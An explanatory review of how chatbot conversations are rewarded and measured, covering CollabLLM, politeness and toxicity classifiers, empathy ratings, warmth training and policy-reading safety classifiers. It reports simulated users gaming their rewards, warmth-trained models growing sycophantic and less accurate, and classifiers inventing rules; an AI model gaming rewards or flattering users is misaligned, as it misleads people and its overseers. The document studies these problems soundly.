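Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score the conversation instead:

conversation reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures the final result, for example whether a program passes its tests. Tokens are the pieces of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for them. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A conversation that solves the task, has a token penalty of 0.3 and scores 0.8 for interactivity gets a reward of 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5.

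To score a reply, the researchers have another language model play the user and continue the conversation several times. The reply's reward is the average over these continuations, which usually run only a couple of turns to save computing power.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code but makes changes the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The other asks what the user needs. A judge that sees only the two replies prefers the code. Both replies score zero on immediate task success, because the code is wrong and the question doesn't solve the task. When the next two or three turns are included, the question does much better.

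Longer conversations score lower in this formula, while Chai was trying to make conversations longer. Unlike someone writing a program, someone talking to a fictional character may not want to finish. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), an interview study with a nearly identical title to See and colleagues' paper, found that how much people value qualities such as humour or active listening in human conversation also depends on its purpose and on who the other person is.

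Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with the original model instructed to ask clarifying questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model's task scores were 5% higher for documents, 18% higher for code and 32% higher for mathematics. Its interactivity scores were 30–54% higher, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward included interactivity.

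The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the models. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and took 10.4% less time. Users of the third model, which was instructed to ask questions, took the longest. One user complained that it asked "the same questions over and over", much like the word-level question bot.

The trained model still asks for clarification too often. On a separate test, it did so on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. Some people in the writing study said the model made them repeat information they had already given.

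#### Who plays the user?

Real users would give the most natural conversations, but *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) points out that experiments with them are hard to scale up or reproduce. Developers therefore rely on simulated users, and in 2026 several teams trained models specifically to act as users.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a chatbot on complete conversations with such a simulator and rewards it for completing the task. One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply helped, the same problem that led Saleh and colleagues to train on whole messages instead of words. To address this, the simulator in *MIMESIS* also produces thoughts and reactions, which the system turns into coaching notes on individual replies.

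The simulated user needs its own reward, which *MUSE* (2026) computes by averaging the scores of the user's messages across the conversation. With an average, an extra message raises the reward only if it scores higher than the average so far. If positive scores were summed instead, every extra message would raise the reward.

Simulated users can also exploit their rewards. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulated user both to pursue a set goal and to write like a person. A simulator rewarded only for covering the goal can put every detail into its first message, which real users rarely do. A chatbot trained with that simulator would not need to learn when to ask a question.

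## Does politeness mean the same thing in every application?

Saleh and colleagues suggested politeness as a reward for technical-support chatbots. To use it, a developer needs a way to score politeness. Most research on measuring politeness starts from a theory that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published in 1978.

In Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, everyone has a "face", a public self-image they want others to respect. Positive face is the desire for approval, and negative face is the desire to be free from interference. A request threatens the listener's negative face, and criticism threatens their positive face. Speakers can reduce these threats with thanks, compliments and greetings, which express approval, or with apologies, hedges and indirect requests such as "could you", which make a demand feel smaller. The theory also predicts that people are less polite when they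 have more power over the listener, so the right amount of politeness depends on the relationship.

### Scoring the wording

*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced what is now known as the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a dataset of about 11,000 rated requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Five US crowdworkers rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale and averaged them for each request. A typical request scores 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7.

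They then calculated the average score of Wikipedia requests that contained particular kinds of wording:

| Wording | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
| "Please" inside a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
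| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 |
| Appeal to fact | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 |

Counting polite words isn't enough, since "please" raises or lowers the score depending on its position.

Raters mostly agreed about the extremes. All five put a request on the same side of the scale for 62% of the least polite quarter of Wikipedia requests and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 3–8% of the requests in between. This is partly a result of the sorting, because a request that divides raters gets an average near the middle. The researchers trained and tested their classifiers only on the top and bottom quarters, so their accuracy figures leave out the harder half of the data:

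| | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | 84% | 68% |
| Classifier trained on Stack Exchange | 75% | 78% |
| New human raters | 87% | 81% |

On Stack Exchange, the Wikipedia classifier's improvement over guessing, which would be 50% accurate, is more than a third smaller than that of a classifier trained on Stack Exchange. This is true even though the two sites are similar, with volunteers writing to each other in English on both. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues nevertheless describe the classifier as effective across domains.

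A chatbot's replies are further from the training data because they are mostly answers, while the corpus contains only requests. Politeness also varies with role. On Stack Overflow, the programming site in the network, people who had asked a question wrote more polite follow-up requests than the people responding to them, as the theory predicts. A level of politeness that is normal for a customer may therefore be unusual for the person helping them.

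### What fails to carry over between languages

For *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected 500 requests in each of nine languages from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had three native speakers rate each one. A multilingual model trained only on English politeness ratings was right 89% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other languages, ranging from 87% in Hindi to 67% in Russian. Individual raters, tested against the other two, were about 90% accurate. Korean raters agreed with each other most, but the model was only 78% accurate in Korean, so vague ratings can't explain its errors there.

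Translating the requests into English first didn't solve the problem. It lowered the model's accuracy slightly in five languages and raised it slightly in four.

Srinivasan and Choi also translated the English list of polite wordings. Requests containing the equivalent of "please" scored above average in every language except Spanish, though they warn that such exceptions could be translation errors. The raters, who were all bilingual, agreed with each other less about English requests than about requests in their native language. A company that hires people to judge politeness in their second language may therefore get noisier labels.

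Formality isn't a good substitute for politeness either. The classifier labelled "Hey, I'm in NYC I'll help you out if your around!" as polite, and "Why do they attempt to sound British?" as impolite. When people rewrote an informal sentence formally, its politeness score rose about 70% of the time, but usually not enough to change the label.

### One support request, three replies

Suppose a customer writes: "My printer stopped working after I changed my Wi-Fi password. What should I do?" The printer still has the old password. Here are three possible replies:

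- **Curt and correct:** "You need to enter the new password in the printer's Wi-Fi menu."
- **Polite and correct:** "Sorry about the trouble. Could you please enter the new password in the printer's Wi-Fi menu?"
- **Polite and evasive:** "Thank you for getting in touch, and sorry about the trouble. Could you please check that everything is set up correctly?"

A crude way to score the wording is to average the corpus scores for the main markers in each reply. The curt reply starts with "you", so it gets −0.30. The polite and correct reply has an apology, "could" and "please", which average 0.44. The evasive reply has the same three markers plus thanks, so it scores highest, at 0.55. A trained classifier would weigh the other words too, but it would still have no information about what is wrong with the printer.

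Now score the replies by what the reader needs. Give 6 points for naming the right step, and divide another 4 between courtesy and making clear that the step is necessary. In support, courtesy might get 3 of the 4, because a customer who feels insulted may leave. For emergency advice, imagine replies in the same three styles to someone with bleach in their eye. Courtesy gets nothing here, because "could you please rinse it" makes an urgent step sound optional. In code review, where one programmer checks another's work, the two qualities might get 2 points each. Colleagues have to keep working together, but the programmer also needs to know whether a change is required or only suggested. (The weights are illustrative.)

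| Reply | Wording alone | Support | Emergency advice | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt and correct | −0.30 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Polite and correct | 0.44 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Polite and evasive | 0.55 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The evasive reply has the best wording score but ranks last in all three applications. Which of the other two replies is better depends on the application. In code review, a hedge can also express real doubt, since a reviewer who writes "this might fail" may be unsure. Rewarding hedges would make it harder to tell whether the reviewer is unsure or just being polite.

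### Empathy ratings and the length of the answer

Human raters can tell an evasive answer from a useful one, but an answer's manner also influences them. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered as volunteers on a Reddit forum. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing who had written which. They preferred the chatbot's answer 79% of the time. On a five-point scale for empathy, the chatbot averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15.

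In one case, someone had hit their head on a metal bar. The physician listed the danger signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list after two paragraphs about concussion. The raters scored the physician's information slightly higher, 4.67 to 4.33, but all three preferred the chatbot's answer, which they had rated twice as high for empathy.

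The chatbot's answers were about four times as long as the physicians', averaging 211 words to 52, and Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. For the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%.

Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, told chatbots to keep to the physicians' average length of 125 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, with 136 and 140 words. They scored 3.17 and 3.28 for empathy, while the physicians scored 2.43. That gap is about half as large as the one Ayers and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the questions and raters differed, but it suggests that length explains only part of the difference in empathy scores.

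In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) looked for other causes. They had 1,454 members of the public rate answers from 65 of the original pairs, and the chatbot again scored higher for empathy. Trained assistants found more reassurance and validation of feelings in its answers, while the physicians' answers seemed much more hurried. Participants' beliefs about who wrote the answers also affected their ratings. The chatbot's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy when participants thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had, a difference that no score based on wording alone could capture.

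Volunteers answering strangers on Reddit may also be brisker than physicians writing to their own patients. In 2026, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations of end-of-life care, and health professionals rated the AI-written and physician-written ones about equally empathetic.

Patients' needs also vary within medicine. In 2025, *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* had a panel of patients judge answers from physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general education, the panel rated both physicians and the chatbot "slightly" or "not" trustworthy about 22% of the time. When the messages involved a medical decision, the figures were 7% for physicians and 49% for the chatbot.

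### Training a model to be warm

If raters reward a warm manner, developers have a reason to train for it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how such training affects accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers in a warmer style, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

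Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
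| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a false belief and emotion | 12.1 points |

The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst-affected models and conditions, since the average increase for plain questions is much lower. But the models did worst with sad or mistaken users, who may most need a correct answer.

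The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives an example relevant to emergency advice. Most models correctly deny that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". This is much like the polite and evasive reply about the printer.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, so training on these conversations doesn't necessarily harm accuracy. A developer who ran only standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge could easily miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals. The one exception was the smallest model, which got worse on the knowledge test.

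Warmth in this experiment meant much more than good manners. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to preserve every fact but also to validate the user's feelings and write as if to "a trusted friend". Validating a feeling is close to agreeing with the belief behind it, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model to say "please" and "thank you" makes it less accurate.

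### The dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training data does much of the damage, whatever its tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, either with the original answers or with warm rewrites. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

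| Test and model | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Misconceptions, Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| General knowledge, Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| General knowledge, Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| General knowledge, DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original answers did at least as much harm as warmth training in four of the six rows. This is good evidence that some of the loss after warmth training can come from the data, but it doesn't explain why cold rewrites did so little harm in the earlier study.

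The two studies also differ in ways that could hide an effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so the training could change the model more. They made the misconceptions test multiple choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models write their answers, which leaves more room for softening or evasion. On the general knowledge test, where models wrote their answers, warmth training did worse than the original answers for two of the three models. The sycophancy test couldn't show much, because the untrained Llama model resisted the user's view in only about 4% of cases.

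Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset that was closer to the tests and varied the tone by subject. Answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. They compared this with using a warm tone for everything. One test measured how often models stayed honest under pressure to contradict what they had stated elsewhere:

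| Model | Before training | Warm for everything | Tone chosen by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Training the models to be warm on every subject made all three less honest, and each was more honest when trained to vary its tone by subject instead. This result supports Ibrahim and colleagues more than the paper's title suggests. However, the uniformly warm models did at least as well on misconceptions and medical knowledge, so neither approach was better overall. The researchers also didn't train a neutral version on this dataset, so the effect of the data is unknown.

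The damage may also depend on how developers produce the warmth. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary warmth training weakened models' safety, while training with a less agreeable persona still made them warmer than before, with less damage to safety.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a tone by subject is only a first step. They assigned one tone to each source of questions, so every medical question got a professional answer. A frightened patient asking about a drug dose may need a precise number and some reassurance in the same reply.

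## What does a toxicity score measure, and what is lost by lowering it?

Few applications need a chatbot that insults people, so low toxicity seems like a goal that could suit them all. Toxicity covers insults, threats, hate speech and other abusive language. For most of the past decade, researchers usually measured it with Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

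### From raters' labels to a probability

Toxicity classifiers are trained on people's ratings of online comments. Jigsaw has published crowdsourced ratings of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a news-comment platform that closed in 2017. Raters choose "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" or "not toxic". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion".

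The classifier then learns to predict the ratings. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one on the Civil Comments data using the share of raters who called each comment toxic. If y is that share and p is the classifier's score, the loss for one comment is:

loss = −y × log p − (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

If three of ten raters call a comment toxic, the target y is 0.3, and the loss is lowest when the predicted score p is also 0.3. A high score therefore means that raters would probably call the text toxic, not that it is very harmful. A mild insult that every rater recognises may score higher than a veiled threat that divides them.

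The score also depends on how common toxic comments are in the data behind it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Jigsaw normalised its scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score are:

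(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12

That is an 11% chance. Welbl and colleagues call Perspective's scores calibrated probabilities, while Hartmann and colleagues say the scores correspond to no real-world quantity. Both could be partly right, because a score can be accurate on a balanced dataset and badly misleading on a real forum.

The criterion was also ill-defined. The published definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters apply the label if either was true. Rude comments don't always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

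### How the score became a target

In 2020, researchers used Perspective to build RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model being tested continues each opening 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. One of the two standard results is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. This is a demanding test, because even if each continuation independently has only a 1% chance of exceeding 0.5, the expected share is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

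*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) notes that researchers frequently use this dataset to compare models and methods for making them less toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data. Other researchers trained models directly against a toxicity classifier, as Saleh and colleagues did with one of their five chatbot rewards.

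Using the same classifier to filter the training data and grade the model hides the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless text in a particular dialect. The filter removes that text, the model learns to avoid the dialect, and the model's toxicity score improves.

#### Changes without notice

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective, with good reason, because slurs and coded insults change. But it didn't number the versions or publish a list of changes, so researchers often didn't know that their measure had changed. When the 2023 study rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic openings by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A researcher who compared a new model's score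 with an older published one could therefore have reported progress that came entirely from the retraining.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help people check old results but can't be used to score a new model's output. They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and rating guidelines. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool and it won't directly help users move to another. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it has the same problem with how toxicity is defined.

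The criticism may make Perspective look worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published more about the tool, including its own bias tests, than most companies do.

### Whose judgement is in the labels?

Some of the best-documented errors involve African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all Black Americans use them and other people do too. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged tweets that the crowdworkers had not put in the category:

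| Training data and category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46% | 9% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26% | 5% |

The first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English, at 94% compared with 88%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The crowdworkers' labels were also related to dialect. To find out whether raters misread the dialect, the researchers collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets. One group of raters saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

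| What raters considered | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 43% | 27% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33% | 23% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30% | 18% |

The extra information changed many labels, though the effect of dialect on what raters personally found offensive wasn't statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that raters may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, and the experiment can't fully separate this from better understanding.

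#### Beliefs and identity

*Annotators with Attitudes*, a later paper by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. The paper's second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found a weaker link in the same direction. More conservative raters in that study also judged posts in African American English to be more offensive.

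Black and white raters in the first study didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, so a developer can't assume that recruiting more Black raters will by itself correct the labels.

Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored above average for racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by everyone else. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers call this part of the study a pilot.

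Goyal, Rosen and colleagues at Jigsaw and Google tested the effect of raters' identity on a much larger scale in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited three groups of US raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five raters from each group judged each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had picked two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

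The average differences were small. The third group's odds of rating a comment more toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ group. For example, if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, the third group would call about 9.6% toxic. The third group's difference from the African American group wasn't statistically significant. The gap was wider for threats, where the third group's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American group.

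The average difference between groups can be small even when they disagree strongly about particular comments, because the African American or LGBTQ group found some comments more toxic than the third group did and others less toxic. On about 12% of comments, the average ratings of the African American group and the third group differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the two identities, compared with about 50% of the comments on which the groups' averages matched.

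With only five raters per group, some gaps this large would arise by chance. Some raters may also not have had a settled view, as the harm ratings in PluriHarms suggest. But the study may have understated the effect of identity, because raters had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, which would exclude people whose idea of toxicity differed a lot from the researchers'.

#### Judging a chatbot's replies

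*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, whereas the studies so far used comments written by people. Each of 123 US raters judged the last reply in all 350 conversations. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 per conversation, compared with three to five per item in most datasets. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any of them counted as a judgement that the reply was unsafe.

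In-house safety experts also labelled each conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have noticed violations that the crowd missed, or applied rules that ordinary people don't share.

The large number of raters also shows how unreliable an ordinary label can be. Suppose 40% of people consider a reply unsafe. A panel of three random raters, deciding by majority vote, would label it unsafe 35% of the time, so the training label would depend largely on which raters were chosen.

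Which group of raters agreed with each other most depended on the measure. Latine raters did by a chance-corrected measure, but white raters did by the share who chose the most popular answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which analysed the same data together with a larger set from the US and India, found that the effects of race, gender and age depend on each other. A developer who adjusts for each one separately could miss some of the differences between groups.

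### What detoxification cost in 2021

Two studies from 2021 measured what else changes when researchers make a language model less toxic. The models were tiny by current standards and weren't trained as chat assistants, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web pages, then trained other versions after removing every page that scored above a chosen limit on Perspective. The table gives the RealToxicityPrompts result for harmless openings and the model's loss on two kinds of web page. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

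| Perspective limit | Pages kept | Openings with a toxic continuation | Loss, least toxic pages | Loss, most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

A moderate filter more than halved measured toxicity with almost no loss on the least toxic pages. The strictest filter reduced toxicity only slightly further, and the model then predicted text only about as well as one a third of its size.

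Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for text about women than for text about men, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. It also worsened them more for tweets in African American English than for other tweets. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, so the filter created the gender gap. The dialect gap already existed because African American English made up only 0.07% of the training pages, and the filter widened it.

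Human raters found the filtered models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before filtering, with differences of at most four percentage points.

#### When most alarms are false

Human raters also confirmed that the models with lower toxicity scores were less toxic on average. Their ratings differed from Perspective's scores mainly on the highest-scoring texts. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

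Some of this is expected as toxic text becomes rarer. Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification reduces toxic texts to 0.5%, only 17% of the flagged ones are, although the classifier hasn't changed. Lowering the score further then mostly means removing harmless text.

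That harmless text often mentioned minorities. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% included the word "gay". Perspective also still rated the model's responses to tweets in African American English as more toxic than those to other tweets, but people found similar, very low levels of toxicity in both.

#### The second study

Xu, Pathak and colleagues found greater losses in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They tried four methods on GPT-2: further training on non-toxic comments, two ways of steering the model away from toxic words during generation, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

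They measured the damage by perplexity, which is exp(loss) and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model chooses between. With one steering method, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Crowdworkers also judged the continuations less fluent than the original GPT-2's for every method except further training. Quality fell more when the opening was in African American English, especially in how well the continuation stayed on topic.

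The researchers note that part of the damage came from training on news comments and testing on tweets. By the same measure, Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter raised perplexity on the least toxic web pages only 1.2-fold (exp(2.47 − 2.30) = 1.19). The damage therefore varies widely with the method and the test, but in both studies it was greatest for text by and about minorities. Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because all four methods depend on data in which harmless text of this kind is too often labeled toxic.

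#### Do current models have the same costs?

It's unclear whether the leading models of 2026 have these problems. *UniDetox* (2025) has some newer evidence from models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2. Putting a safety instruction before the prompt did little to reduce toxicity in most of them and made their output much less varied. But these models are also several generations old, and less varied output is a different problem from poor coverage of minorities.

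Current models are trained on far more text in every dialect, and developers now shape their behaviour mostly after the initial training, so the old damage could be much smaller. But a reward based on labels with the same bias could still teach a model to avoid harmless text about minorities. A developer could test for this by giving a model matched requests in different dialects before and after safety training, and having speakers of those dialects judge the answers.

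### One slur in three applications

A classifier that receives only a sentence gives it the same score wherever it appears. Consider "Nice shot, you [slur]." In the 2019 study of dialect, Perspective scored a friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur at 90% and "What's up, bro!" at 7%, so we can assume that it would score this sentence highly too. What a developer should do about it depends on where it appears:

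| Where the sentence appears | What matters | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Game chat, to a stranger | Whether it is an attack | Hide the message and warn the sender |
| Game chat, between friends who use the word for themselves | Whether anyone objects | Probably leave it alone |
| A harassment victim's report | Who sent it, and how often | Keep the exact words as evidence and explain how to report them |
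| A moderation tool | Which rule it breaks | Show it to the moderator and name the rule |

In the game, the score is at least a reason to look at the message. In the victim's report, it is no evidence about the writer, because the writer is quoting somebody else. A support chatbot that blocks toxic input would turn away the people it is meant to help. One trained to minimise the toxicity of its own replies would learn to omit the slur when drafting a complaint, even if the complaint needs the exact wording.

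A high toxicity score is correct for the player's message but wrong for the moderation tool's explanation if the explanation only quotes the message. A high score can also be useful to a victim. Jigsaw's researchers built a prototype called Harassment Manager to help female journalists and activists document abuse, which requires keeping the toxic messages.

Jigsaw's researchers found that seeing the surrounding conversation changed a significant share of people's toxicity labels, making some comments seem more toxic and others less. In the same study, giving classifiers that context didn't make them more accurate. Current language models are much better at using context than those classifiers were, but they still can't tell whether two players are friends unless the developer supplies that information.

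### Classifiers that read the developer's policy

A newer kind of classifier takes a written policy as input each time it is used. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, which anyone can download. The developer supplies the policy and the content to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing a rule means retraining it.

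OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, descriptions of what does and doesn't violate the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. It also suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. The game company could write that a slur aimed at another player is a violation, that quoting one in a complaint isn't, and that a moderator should decide cases where the players may be friends. The moderation tool could use the same model with a different policy to identify only which rule a message breaks.

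This solves part of the problem Perspective's users had, because a developer who keeps a copy of the model and the policy can repeat a measurement years later. But Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track changes to policy prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to models. They also point out that whoever writes such a prompt gets to define toxicity.

#### How well do they follow the policy?

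OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy:

| Model | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% |
| OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |

These figures understate how often a model judges a single policy correctly. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. Its guide warns that adding policies slightly reduces accuracy. The results date from October 2025, and newer models may do better.

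OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models. The models are also slow and expensive, and in some of OpenAI's launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its internal version reviews. This saves money but brings back some of the old risk, because if the small classifier misses a veiled threat that contains no familiar insult, the model that reads the policy never receives the threat.

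OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can also include invented content, such as rules that aren't in the policy. A moderator should therefore check even a convincing explanation against the policy.

A better model could fix many of these errors, but people would still have to decide what the policy should be. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. In the DICES conversations, experts disagreed with the majority of crowd raters 34% of the time, so a classifier that matched those experts perfectly would have disagreed with the majority just as often.

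## What counts as a good conversation in customer service, medicine, mental health and tutoring?

Who can decide what makes a conversation good depends on the field. An airline can look up whether a customer ended up on the right flight. A physician can judge whether medical advice was safe, but another physician may disagree. A teacher can judge whether a tutor explained a problem well, but only a later test can show whether the student learned.

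### Customer service: checking what the agent did

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by checking the company's database after each conversation. One language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The model being tested plays the agent. It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the database of a shop or an airline. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

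In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows one return or one exchange per order, so the agent can't do both. The customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The instructions leave only one correct outcome: the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is:

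score = (database matches the answer key) × (messages contain the required facts)

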